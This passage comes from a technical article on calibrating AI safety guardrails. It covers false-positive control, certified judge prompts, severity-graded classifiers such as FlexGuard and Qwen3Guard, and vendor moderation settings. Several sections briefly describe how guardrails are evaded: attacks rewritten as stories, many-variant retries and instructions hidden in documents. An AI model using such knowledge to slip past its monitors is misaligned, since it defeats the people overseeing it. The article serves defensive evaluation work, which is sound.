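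Their remedy is to choose a stricter rank, so that the chance of exceeding the target is at most some small δ, such as 5%. Suppose the operator sets the threshold just above the *m*th-highest benign score. Let *q* be the score that exactly α of all benign traffic exceeds. The threshold's true FPR is above α only if the *m*th-highest calibration score is below *q*, which means that fewer than *m* calibration scores are above *q*. Each calibration score has an α chance of being above *q*, so the number above it follows a binomial distribution, and

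$$P(\text{FPR} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \binom{n}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

The operator chooses the largest *m* for which this sum is at most δ. The sum gives the following results for 2,000 benign inputs and a target of 1%:

| Threshold just above | Calibration inputs flagged | Average true FPR | Chance that true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th-highest score (conformal rule) | 19 | 1.00% | 47% |
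| 14th-highest score | 13 | 0.70% | 6.5% |
| 13th-highest score (Neyman–Pearson rule, 95% confidence) | 12 | 0.65% | 3.8% |

The extra assurance reduces detection somewhat, because the Neyman–Pearson rule uses only about two-thirds of the permitted FPR on average. A larger calibration set makes this loss smaller. With 20,000 benign inputs, the same rule gives an average FPR of about 0.9%.

There is also a minimum sample. The strictest available choice is to set the threshold just above the highest benign score, and its FPR still exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For this to be at most δ, the operator needs

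$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate (FPR) is at most 1%, an operator needs at least 299 benign inputs. For a target of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995. An operator who has only the minimum gets a very strict threshold for flagging an input. With 299 inputs, the average FPR is 0.33%, a third of the target.

The Neyman–Pearson rule suits an operator who runs one guardrail and has promised to keep its false-positive rate below a limit. A company that calibrates hundreds of guardrails, each on its own data, may care more about total false flags, which depend on the average rate that the conformal rule controls. The Neyman–Pearson rule also requires a slightly stronger assumption, because its binomial formula needs the calibration inputs to be independent, not just exchangeable.

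Both rules assume that the operator fixes the target before looking at the results. An operator who compares twenty thresholds and keeps the best-looking one is more likely to choose one whose true FPR is higher than its FPR in the sample. Bates and colleagues give a bound that holds for every threshold at once, so the operator can choose after seeing the results, but this bound is looser. With 1,000 benign inputs and 90% confidence, the bound for a threshold with a nominal FPR of 2.5% is about 3.8%.

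### ConformalGuard

Bista and colleagues tested the conformal rule on 39,935 public emails they had assembled, scoring them with three models. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on part of the data, and prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, two older general-purpose models, to give a probability of phishing. Only 29% of the unwanted emails were phishing and the rest were ordinary spam, so the results concern unwanted email in general. They may not carry over to chat.

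The ordinary thresholds came from a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, and the conformal thresholds came from a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails. The target false-positive rate was 1%. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: FPR | Ordinary threshold: detection rate | Conformal threshold: FPR | Conformal threshold: detection rate |
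|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

With Claude, the ordinary threshold wrongly flagged four times as many emails as intended. The conformal threshold met the target, but detection fell by 6.3 percentage points. Rescaling the scores with temperature scaling or isotonic regression before setting an ordinary threshold changed nothing for Claude or GPT-4o. This is expected because such corrections rarely change how a score ranks inputs, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) also argue in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

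The comparison probably makes the conformal method look better than it is. Sampling noise can't explain the 4.0% FPR of Claude's ordinary threshold, because a threshold with that FPR should flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, and a 1% limit allows only 17. The most likely explanation is that many emails had the same score as the threshold and the ordinary method flagged them all. If so, an operator could have got the conformal result by setting an ordinary threshold just above that score. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary threshold could match the conformal one exactly if someone chose it using the test labels.

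Neither method can create operating points that the scores don't provide. Bista and colleagues found that GPT-4o's conformal threshold was the same for every target FPR they tested from 0.1% to 1%, and that Claude's was the same at 1% and 5%. They would reject the GPT-4o scorer for use at a 1% FPR because it misses 44% of unwanted emails.

They then tried to get finer scores from GPT-4o by sampling its answers at random and averaging three runs. A single random run produced 33 distinct scores, and the average of three produced 105. With the conformal threshold, the detection rate was 28.5% for one run and 73.2% for the average of three, both at an FPR of about 0.5%. Compared with GPT-4o's original score, which used no random sampling, averaging raised the detection rate less, from 56.4% to 73.2%, and raised the FPR from 0.1% to 0.5%. The single random run had more distinct scores than the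 original but detected far less, so more distinct scores don't improve detection if the differences between them are mostly noise.

Another option is to flag a random share of a tied group. With GPT-4o, this raised detection to 80.0% at an average FPR of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions depended on the random draw, and two draws gave different decisions on 7.0% of emails. Someone whose harmful message falls in the tied group could send it again, and it might get through.

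Bista and colleagues also repeated the BERT test with smaller calibration sets. The FPR averaged 0.6% at every size, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points for 100 emails, 0.3 for 500, 0.2 for 1,000 and 0.0 for 2,000. The last figure is zero only because they drew every set from the same 2,000 emails, so each set of 2,000 was identical. By the beta distribution, fresh sets of 2,000 would give a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Their advice to use at least 1,000 legitimate emails is a bare minimum for a 1% target, since only about ten of those emails would score above the threshold.

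Finally, they calibrated on legitimate emails from one source and tested on those from another, using the archive of the energy company Enron and SpamAssassin, a public collection for testing spam filters. When they calibrated BERT on Enron emails, its FPR on SpamAssassin emails was 2.1%, double the target. GPT-4o's FPR was zero in that test, but 1.7% when they calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron. Claude's stayed below 1% in both. The SpamAssassin test had only 801 emails, so BERT's 2.1% is about 17 false flags, compared with about nine when the calibration emails also came from SpamAssassin.

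### Limiting missed attacks instead

The methods so far limit false flags but don't control the detection rate. An operator more worried about misses can apply the same methods to harmful inputs, counting up from the lowest score. To be 95% confident of missing no more than 10% of attacks, the operator needs at least 29 labelled attacks under the Neyman–Pearson formula. With exactly 29, the threshold must be the lowest score among them.

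An operator can also calculate both the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR within its limit and the highest threshold that keeps misses within theirs. If the first is lower than the second, any threshold between them satisfies both limits. If it is higher, no threshold does, and the operator has to relax a limit or find a better guardrail.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) covers guardrails that have no threshold to adjust. The guardrail in the paper is a general-purpose language model that reads a text and outputs only BLOCK or ALLOW, and many providers don't release the token probabilities behind such outputs. The operator can still change the model's system prompt. Each version of the prompt has its own FPR and missed-attack rate, so the operator chooses between versions instead of choosing a threshold. Unlike thresholds,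 the versions have no natural order from lenient to strict.

The simpler procedure, CPS, generates 20 versions from training data and tests each one on a separate certification set. It then calculates each version's Clopper–Pearson upper confidence bound, which is the highest missed-attack rate still compatible with the number of misses observed. Because the version that scores best out of 20 will look better than it is, partly by luck, CPS divides the permitted 10% chance of error equally among them, leaving 0.5% each. It discards every version whose bound is above the limit and picks the remaining one that passes the most benign inputs.

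A smaller certification set requires a lower observed miss rate to certify the same limit. One of the test datasets, Deepset, had only 149 attacks for certification. To certify a missed-attack rate of at most 10%, a version could miss no more than five of them, or 3.4%. With the 903 attacks available in a larger dataset, BIPIA, it could miss about 67, or 7.4%.

If none of the 20 versions qualifies, CPS returns nothing. A second procedure, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites the instructions for up to 20 rounds. In each round, one rewrite is meant to pass more benign inputs and another to catch more attacks. Repeated testing on the same certification set could produce instructions that fit that set's quirks, so CRISP checks a version against the set only if that version already looks safe on the training data. The check usually shows only whether the training estimate was cautious enough. If it wasn't,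 the check returns a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed allowance. The search stops when the allowance runs out.

The results below are for BIPIA, where the attacks are instructions hidden in documents. Each pair gives the share of attacks missed and the share of benign documents blocked, both measured on a separate test set.

| Judge | Missed-attack limit | CPS: missed / benign blocked | CRISP: missed / benign blocked |
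|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6% / 16% | 2% / 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12% / 14% | 11% / 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% / 12% | 20% / 14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | None certified | 1% / 22% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | None certified | 14% / 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17% / 14% | 18% / 11% |

Jawad and colleagues split the BIPIA data 50 different ways and ran CRISP on each split with missed-attack limits of 20% and 30%. CRISP certified a version in 99 of the 100 runs, and every certified version stayed within its limit. The missed-attack rates averaged 9% and 15%, about half the limits, so the method is more cautious than it needs to be.

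The resulting FPR is very high. Even the best of these versions blocked 11% of benign documents, about a hundred times the rate of outright refusals that most operators would accept. CRISP with GPT-4o mini and a 10% limit blocked 42% of them, while CPS met the same limit and blocked 16%. The judges did much better on Deepset, where the attacks are direct. At the 20% limit, CRISP with GPT-5.4 mini missed 5% of attacks and blocked 1% of benign prompts. But that test had only 55 attacks and 77 benign prompts, so 1% is a single prompt.

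### Why the bound covers only the attacks sampled

The Clopper–Pearson bound treats each attack in the certification set as a random draw from the attacks that the guardrail will face. A similar assumption is often reasonable for benign inputs, because most users aren't trying to change their scores. Berlin observes that benign traffic stays comparatively stable while malicious traffic changes quickly, and that new attacks are hard to list in advance. Attackers look for whatever the guardrail misses, so a successful guardrail gives them a reason to change which attacks they use.

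The Gemini probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 8.6% of plainly written attacks and 42.5% of those rewritten as stories, so its overall missed-attack rate depends heavily on the mix. If a certification set had nine plain attacks for every rewritten one, the probe would miss about 12%, and with enough examples the operator could certify a limit of 15%. If attackers then switched entirely to stories, the same probe would miss 42.5%, far above the certified limit. Adding more attacks to the set in the same proportions would bring the limit closer to 12% but would not make it apply to the new mix. An operator who knows of several kinds of attack can certify a separate limit for each, which protects against changes in their proportions but not against a new kind.

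A bound on single attempts also doesn't limit what a persistent attacker can do. Jawad and colleagues took 30 BIPIA attacks, made many variants of each and counted an attack as successful if the judge allowed any variant. With instructions from two ordinary prompt optimisers, which maximise average accuracy, the judge allowed 80% of the attacks within 40 variants for one optimiser and 100 for the other. With CRISP's instructions at the 10% limit, it allowed at most two attacks (7%) after 100 variants. But those instructions also block 42% of benign documents, compared with 10% and 12% for the optimisers' instructions, so much of the difference may come from strictness rather than certification.

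## Adjusting strictness from one deployment to another

The methods for setting a threshold assume a single definition of harmful input, but the definition often differs between deployments of the same guardrail. The simplest approach is to give each deployment its own threshold, which works only if more harmful content gets higher scores.

### Confidence and severity

Most guardrails learn from examples labelled safe or unsafe, so their score reflects how likely an input is to break the rule behind those labels. A crude insult, for example, is clearly a violation, but a mild one. A question about which common medicines are deadliest in combination could come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning.

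| | Chance that a strict rule forbids it | Chance that a loose rule forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 99% | 1% |
| Question about medicines | 60% | 55% |

A guardrail trained on strict labels would score the insult 0.99 and the question 0.60. An operator who wants loose enforcement needs to allow the insult and flag the question, but any threshold high enough to allow the insult also allows the question.

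In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested real guardrails for this problem. They graded harmful answers from level 1 to level 4 and compared the grades with the probability each guardrail assigned to "unsafe". Among the 279 queries with several answers of different severity, the probabilities ranked the answers in the wrong order for 56 queries with Llama Guard 3, 70 with MD-Judge and 80 with the team's own guardrail, BingoGuard. For Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard, the average probability was above 0.9 at every level.

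Those averages presumably cover only the answers that the guardrail flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 10.2% of level 1 answers, so even if every flagged answer scored 1 and every other answer just under 0.5, the average over all level 1 answers would be at most about 0.55, which is below the reported average. Llama Guard 3's detection rate did rise with severity, from 10% at level 1 to 46% at level 2 and 77% at level 3, then fell slightly to 75% at level 4. Its score therefore separates the mildest harm from the rest fairly well, but among flagged answers it is a poor guide to how harmful each one is.

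Scores for a single kind of harm can overlap too. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of suicide risk, used the self-harm scores from OpenAI's moderation service to sort text into four clinical levels: indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt. It reports that the scores tended to rise with severity, but ideation and behaviour overlapped so much that no fixed threshold separated them cleanly.

Operators have at least five ways to adjust strictness, and only some of them avoid this problem.

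| Route | What the operator changes | Settings available |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Threshold on the guardrail's confidence | Nearly continuous, but poorly ordered by severity |
| Severity levels | Lowest level to flag | Four in BingoGuard |
| Strict and loose modes | Whether to flag a middle label | Two in Qwen3Guard |
| Written policy | Rules in the guardrail's prompt | Unlimited, but with unpredictable effects |
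| Severity score | Threshold on the score | About a hundred in FlexGuard |

### Severity levels

BingoGuard outputs a safe or unsafe verdict and a severity level from 0 (safe) to 4. Yin and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of 11 topics. For invasion of privacy, general discussion of the subject is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3, and instructions that someone could act on directly are level 4. Other factors, such as whether the harm falls on one person or a group, can also raise the level.

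Few public datasets grade severity, so the BingoGuard team made its own training data. They collected between 273 and 502 human-checked examples per severity level and used part of each set to fine-tune separate language models to write answers at that level. They labeled each new answer with the level of the model that wrote it. Human annotators graded the 988 answers in the test set. BingoGuard's F1, averaged over the levels, was 78.4%, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so people would probably also disagree about some of the answers BingoGuard got wrong.

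The levels are useful for adjusting strictness, but there is little sign that they improve detection. In the paper's comparison, the 8-billion-parameter guardrail had an average F1 of 84.1% on public benchmarks with severity training and 84.5% without it, although the abstract claims a significant improvement from this training.

A strict deployment also has to apply the levels to every answer, not just those already flagged as unsafe, because BingoGuard's safe-or-unsafe verdict catches only 19.3% of level 1 answers. Yin and colleagues left that level out of the verdict's training data because including it had worsened results on other benchmarks. They suggest this may be because such answers count as safe under other policies. The severity training covers only answers, so an operator who grades prompts with BingoGuard is using it outside its training.

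### Strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard labels inputs as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode flags controversial inputs and loose mode passes them. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls the three labels severity levels, but "controversial" is closer to a measure of doubt because of how the Qwen team created it. They split the training data in half and, on each half, trained one lenient and one strict classifier by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example "controversial" if the two classifiers disagreed.

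This procedure finds examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, whether the possible harm is small or large. In the earlier example, both classifiers might label the insult unsafe but give different labels to the question on medicines. Loose mode would then flag the insult and pass the question, when a loose rule should do the opposite.

The modes do help a guardrail match different labelling policies. These are F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter version on four sets of prompts:

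| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1% | 82.5% |

The published average over seven English prompt benchmarks is 90.0%, but it uses the better mode's score on each benchmark. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2% (strict) or 86.3% (loose), slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which has no modes. The 90.0% figure is fair only for an operator who already knows which mode fits their policy, and they need labelled examples to find that out.

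The same switch can also affect languages differently. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, going from strict to loose lowered the F1 from 92.1% to 74.8% in English and from 88.4% to 43.5% in Arabic. Loose mode isn't always worse outside English, though. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports another multilingual comparison in which loose mode averaged 87.1 and strict mode averaged 78.9. Operators should therefore test both modes in each language they serve.

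### A policy written in the prompt

Some guardrails take the operator's rules as part of their input. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes one that accepts rules such as a limit of three sentences per answer. *SingGuard* (2026) describes another that has a built-in list of more than 80 types of risk, which the operator can shorten, extend or replace. Adjustable rules suit deployments that differ on one subject. A platform can permit sexual content and keep its other rules strict, whereas changing a single threshold makes enforcement stricter or looser for every kind of harm.

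Language models do respond to the wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models as judges and replaced a strict rubric with a lenient one. Nearly all the verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe, as they should, but the share that changed varied by model: 32.0% for Claude Haiku, 35.0% for Gemini Flash and 70.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. An operator who changes models therefore can't assume that the old policy text will produce the old strictness.

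A guardrail may also give the right verdict without relying on the rule in question. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking unsafe examples and deleting only the rules that each one broke, so that the correct verdict became safe. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, although trained to follow custom rules, did so in only 36%. Such failures matter most for loose deployments, because deleting a rule is the obvious way to permit something.

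Newer guardrails may follow policies better, but the advantage of specialised training is still unclear. On a test with changing policies, *AdaGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 88.2% for its own 4-billion-parameter guardrail and 88.8% for Gemma-4-26B, a larger general-purpose model. The choice of test also matters. *SafePyramid* (2026) points out that an existing benchmark for custom rules includes instructions such as a ban on emojis, and that following those is different from applying a safety policy.

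An operator can combine a policy in the prompt with a threshold on the resulting score, but then has to set the threshold again whenever the policy's wording changes.

### FlexBench

Ding and colleagues released FlexBench in February 2026 to compare these routes. It grades severity in five tiers, from benign to extreme. Content counts as unsafe above the first tier under the strict rule, above the second under the moderate rule, and above the third under the loose rule. The test set has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompts with answers, all in English and drawn from existing public benchmarks. Another 400 items are for tuning thresholds.

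A language model first suggested a category and tier for each item and gave its reasons. Human annotators then checked and corrected the suggestions in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled any disagreements. The model's help raised the annotators' speed from about 25 items an hour to 90, or 40 seconds per item. The final labels matched the model's suggestions for 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers. Although the annotators changed many suggestions, they may still have chosen tiers closer to the model's than they would have without seeing them.

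To test guardrails that output only a verdict, Ding and colleagues calculated a score from the token probabilities and tuned a separate threshold for each rule. They did the same with levels for guardrails that have them. General-purpose models received written instructions for each rule instead. The results for prompts, as F1, include their own guardrail, FlexGuard, with two ways of choosing its thresholds:

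| Guardrail and route | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, token probability | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% | 75.1% |
| BingoGuard, levels | 81.8% | 72.5% | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5, written policy | 71.0% | 77.6% | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Doubao-1.8, written policy | 78.1% | 79.9% | 73.8% | 77.3% |
| FlexGuard, rubric thresholds | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% | 80.3% |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% | 81.8% |

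Qwen3Guard scores nearly as well as FlexGuard under the strict rule but 11 points worse under the loose one. Its score falls from 83.0% under the strict rule to 67.1% under the loose rule, a drop of about 16 percentage points. Ding and colleagues give the drop as 19.2%, which is relative to the starting value. Tuning Qwen3Guard's threshold added only 0.4 points under each rule. Without tuning, its strict mode scored 82.6% under the strict rule and its loose mode scored 66.7% under the loose rule.

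### How FlexGuard learns a severity score

FlexGuard is a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning, a category of harm and a score from 0 to 100. Ding and colleagues needed severity scores to train it, but their training data, from the public datasets Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, has only safe and unsafe labels, so they used a larger model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, to score severity.

The judge scores each example using a detailed rubric that gives each tier a band of 20 points. For violence in an answer, a refusal scores 0 to 5, an outburst such as wanting to hit someone 25 to 30, a vague threat of revenge 45 to 50, and a complete plan 90 to 100. Within each band, the score also depends on how much of the text concerns the harm and how specific it is. On 1,000 examples that people had graded from scratch, the judge's scores had a rank correlation with the human tiers of 0.83 for prompts and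 0.81 for answers. The judge got the exact tier right for about two-thirds of the examples, so its ordering is much more reliable than its choice of tier.

Some of the judge's scores conflict with the original labels. The next step removes these conflicts by squeezing the scores of safe examples into the range 0 to 40 and those of unsafe ones into 40 to 100. If *r*′ is the judge's score, the new score is

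$$r = \begin{cases} 0.4\,r' & \text{if the example is labelled safe} \\ 40 + 0.6\,r' & \text{if the example is labelled unsafe} \end{cases}$$

A raw score of 90 on an example labelled safe becomes 36, and a raw score of 20 on one labelled unsafe becomes 52. This adjustment raised the judge's agreement with human tiers from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on answers.

Ding and colleagues then trained FlexGuard in two stages. In the first, supervised training, it learned to imitate the judge's reasoning and the rescaled scores. The second used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each example and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer earns 1 point for the right category and loses 1 for a wrong category. The score earns up to 2 more points, according to its distance from the target:

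$$2 - \frac{4\,|\hat r - r|}{\max(r,\;100 - r)}$$

Here *r̂* is FlexGuard's score and *r* is the target. If the target is 52 and FlexGuard gives 39, the error is 13 out of a maximum possible 52, and FlexGuard earns 1 point. If it gave 0, it would lose 2 points. A near miss therefore earns a much higher reward than a gross error, which rewarding only the right verdict wouldn't ensure.

A FlexGuard operator can use the rubric's thresholds, which are 20 for the strict rule, 40 for the moderate and 60 for the loose, or can try every threshold on labelled validation data and keep the one with the highest F1. Ding and colleagues call the second method calibrated thresholding. They also describe the score itself as calibrated, but a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm. Neither method holds the FPR at a chosen level.

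To find out which training steps mattered, they trained simpler versions, with these results on prompts:

| Training | Average F1 | Worst F1 of the three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe labels only | 64.3% | 59.5% |
| Random scores consistent with those labels | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| Rescaled judge scores, supervised only | 77.9% | 72.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement for the category only | 69.7% | 59.6% |
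| Full FlexGuard | 81.8% | 78.3% |

The random scores show that a 0-to-100 scale does not help by itself. Most of the improvement comes from the judge's severity scores. Reinforcement raises the average by about 4 points when it rewards accurate scores and lowers it by 8 when it rewards only the category. The comparison with the first version may exaggerate the benefit of severity training, because that version is a weak guardrail, with an average 11 points below Qwen3Guard's.

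### What the rescaling distorts

The rescaling assumes that the boundary between the original safe and unsafe labels is also the boundary between the low and moderate tiers. An example labelled unsafe can't score below 40, however mild it is, so FlexGuard can't learn about the low tier from these examples. If a petty insult is labelled unsafe in Aegis 2.0 and the judge gives it 25, rescaling raises its score to 55, in the moderate tier.

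Scores that already agreed with the label change too. An unsafe example with a raw score of 50 moves from the middle of the moderate tier to 70, in the high tier. The loose rule should pass moderate harm, but for unsafe examples the rubric threshold of 60 now corresponds to a raw score of only 33. If FlexGuard has learned these inflated scores, it will flag too much under the loose rule. That would fit the results on answers, where tuning the threshold raised F1 from 77.0% to 82.4% under the loose rule and made almost no difference under the other two rules.

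FlexGuard's written reasoning doesn't reliably explain its scores either. In a published example, the reasoning reaches a score of 94 for a description of torture by adding bonuses to a base of 80. The rubric has no base of 80, and its highest tier starts from 90, so the same bonuses would have brought the total to 104. The final tier is right, but an operator who reviews flags shouldn't assume the arithmetic produced the score.

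No single severity score can rank inputs correctly under every rule. Suppose one input is certain to be moderately harmful and another is equally likely to be harmless or extremely harmful. The first should rank higher under a strict rule, because it is certain to be a violation, but the second should rank higher under a loose rule that permits moderate harm, because only the second might be a violation. A guardrail could handle both rules by giving a probability for each severity tier, but FlexGuard outputs one number.

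### How much of the difference is real

F1 tends to fall as unsafe items become rarer, and unsafe items make up 50% of FlexBench under the strict rule but only 25% under the loose one. One way to remove this effect is to assume that a guardrail is equally accurate on safe and unsafe items, then calculate the accuracy that would produce its published F1.

| Rule | Unsafe items | F1 of flagging everything | Qwen3Guard: F1 | Equivalent accuracy | FlexGuard: F1 | Equivalent accuracy |
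|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 66.7% | 83.0% | 83% | 84.0% | 84% |
| Moderate | 37.5% | 54.5% | 75.2% | 80% | 83.1% | 87% |
| Loose | 25% | 40.0% | 67.1% | 80% | 78.3% | 88% |

By this estimate, Qwen3Guard gets only slightly worse under the loose rule, and most of its 16-point fall in F1 comes from the changing mix. FlexGuard gets better as the rule loosens, which makes sense because a score ordered by severity makes extreme harm easier to tell from everything else. It still leads by 8 points under the loose rule. The table assumes equal error rates because Ding and colleagues don't publish the real ones. Even so, it suggests that ordinary guardrails are less brittle than their F1 scores imply and that a severity score helps.

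The third column also explains some odd results. After tuning, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of exactly 66.7% under the strict rule on both prompts and answers, so the tuned threshold very probably flags everything. No operator would use that threshold, even though it is the best by F1 because the default verdicts score only 48.3% on prompts.

On answers under the moderate rule, WildGuard's default verdicts score an F1 of 77.5%, but its tuned result is 54.55%, again the value for flagging everything. BingoGuard fell from 79.1% to 72.5% after tuning on prompts under the same rule. A search for the highest F1 should have found thresholds that score at least close to the defaults, so the tuning of some competitors seems to have gone wrong. Qwen3Guard's loose mode also beat its tuned threshold on answers under all three rules.

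These problems matter because FlexGuard's lead on answers is small. Ding and colleagues report a 9.64% improvement over GPT-5, but the averages in their table are 80.3% for FlexGuard and 77.4% for GPT-5, a relative improvement of 3.7%. Without any tuning, Qwen3Guard's loose mode averages 77.8%. FlexGuard's worst F1 on answers is 75.8%, one point above BingoGuard's.

The test of the written policies was also unfair. In the published instructions, the strict and moderate versions give the same refusal standard for judging prompts, and the moderate and loose versions give the same one for judging answers, so GPT-5 had to apply different rules without being told how they differed. Even the strict version requires refusal only where there is usable guidance for wrongdoing, which leaves out most insults and other mild content that FlexBench counts as unsafe under the strict rule. The results are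 therefore weak evidence of how well a carefully written policy would work.

FlexGuard, by contrast, learned from scores produced with the same prompt and rubric as FlexBench's suggested labels. The same model probably produced both, since the published agreement rates between model and annotators for FlexBench are identical to those of Doubao-1.6-Pro on the training data. The other guardrails learned their own developers' policies, so some of their errors are disagreements with this rubric.

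FlexGuard loses its lead on benchmarks that other teams labelled. Its F1 on five public sets of prompts averages about 84%, the same as BingoGuard and Qwen3Guard's loose mode. For answers, the published average is 88.3%, but the six individual results average 87.6%, the same as Qwen3Guard's loose mode. Ding and colleagues presented the work at ACL, a peer-reviewed conference, in July 2026, but an independent test on another team's severity labels would be stronger support.

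An operator with an FPR limit can't use F1 to check whether a guardrail meets it. On a test set that is half unsafe, an F1 of 84% is compatible with any FPR from 0% to 38%. FlexGuard might work well at an FPR of 1%, or its whole-number scores might be too coarse to provide a usable threshold there. It also samples its answers at random in these tests, so its score for the same input can vary between runs.

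### Setting strictness for a new deployment

An operator can get much further by testing a few hundred examples from their own deployment than by comparing published averages. Here is a workable procedure:

1. Write down the boundary. For each kind of harm, collect pairs of similar inputs where the policy permits one and forbids the other, such as a joke about drinking and a dare to drink a whole bottle of spirits. The dimensions in BingoGuard's rubrics, such as discussion against instruction, are useful prompts for finding them.
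2. Label several hundred inputs by tier of severity, with two people working independently on at least some of them. Include ordinary traffic as well as boundary cases. If the labellers often disagree, the policy needs rewriting before anyone tunes a threshold.
3. Use part of the labels to find a tuned threshold, and compare it with the default on the rest.
4. Report the FPR and detection rate at both thresholds, along with F1.

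Labelling inputs by tier instead of as safe or unsafe takes slightly more effort. But when another deployment needs a looser rule, the operator can move the line between tiers, as FlexBench does, without labelling the inputs again.

Suppose a guardrail scores inputs from 0 to 100 and has a default threshold of 40, and tuning produces a candidate threshold of 52. The operator has held out 400 labelled inputs, 300 that the policy permits and 100 that it forbids.

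| | Default threshold, 40 | Tuned threshold, 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs flagged | 24 (FPR 8%) | 9 (FPR 3%) |
| Forbidden inputs flagged | 82 (detection rate 82%) | 74 (detection rate 74%) |
| F1 | 80% | 81% |

The default and tuned thresholds have almost the same F1. The tuned threshold raises fewer than half as many false flags but misses eight more forbidden inputs, so the choice depends on how bad each error is for this deployment. If the tuned threshold had been only slightly better on both kinds of error, the default would be the safer choice, because a threshold tuned on a few hundred inputs may be overfitted to them. The 3% also comes from a set with many boundary cases and only 300 permitted inputs, so checking a target such as 0.1% requires a separate and much larger sample of ordinary benign traffic.

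An operator who runs the same guardrail at two levels of strictness should also check the inputs on which the two policies differ. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for images. It pairs two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image and counts the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A guardrail that flags everything gets half of these verdicts right but none of the pairs. With a severity score, a pair is correct when the input's score is at or above the strict deployment's threshold and below the loose one's. If few of these inputs fall between the two thresholds, changing the threshold mostly changes how many errors the guardrail makes, and the operator needs a different score or a written policy to change what it permits.

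## Strictness settings in commercial moderation services

Many operators use a guardrail from a large vendor and adjust it with the vendor's settings. OpenAI returns scores and leaves the thresholds to the operator. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also offer named settings, such as "low" and "high", which stand for thresholds the vendor has chosen. With all four, the operator can set a different threshold for each category of harm. None of the vendors' guides to these settings, in the versions from June to November 2026, gives the false positive rate (FPR) for any setting.

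### Settings on probability and settings on severity

As of June 2026, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that gives each answer from Gemini two scores per category, one for the probability that the answer is harmful and one for the severity of the harm. In a sample output, an answer scores 0.95 (high) for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 (medium) for its severity.

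If every service rated this answer the same way, the named settings would have these effects:

| Service | Setting acts on | Most lenient active setting | Middle setting | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure (Microsoft) | Severity | High: passes | Medium: blocks | Low: blocks |
| Bedrock (Amazon) | Confidence | Low: blocks | Medium: blocks | High: blocks |
| Gemini API (Google) | Probability | Block few: blocks | Block some: blocks | Block most: blocks |

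Only a severity setting can let this answer through, because its probability is high and its severity is low. Conversely, Azure blocks an answer with a low probability and a high severity at all three settings, while the other two services block it only at their strictest. Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API's guide as of October 2026, gives a similar example in which "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes worse violence.

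The same setting name can also have opposite meanings in different services. In August 2026, AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defined "Low" as a filter strength that blocks only content classed as harmful with high confidence. In Azure, "Low" means that the guardrail flags content of low severity and above, so it flags the most. An operator who moved from Bedrock to Azure and kept every category at Low would go from the most lenient active setting to the strictest. In June 2026, Microsoft labeled Low the "least restrictive" and High the "most restrictive" in its table of settings, although the descriptions beside those labels showed the opposite.

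### What each number stands for

OpenAI's moderation service returns a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories. As of November 2026, OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence that the input contains that kind of content. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) goes further and describes the scores as calibrated probabilities that content violates OpenAI's policies. Even if the scores are calibrated on OpenAI's test data, they won't be calibrated on traffic where violations are more or less common.

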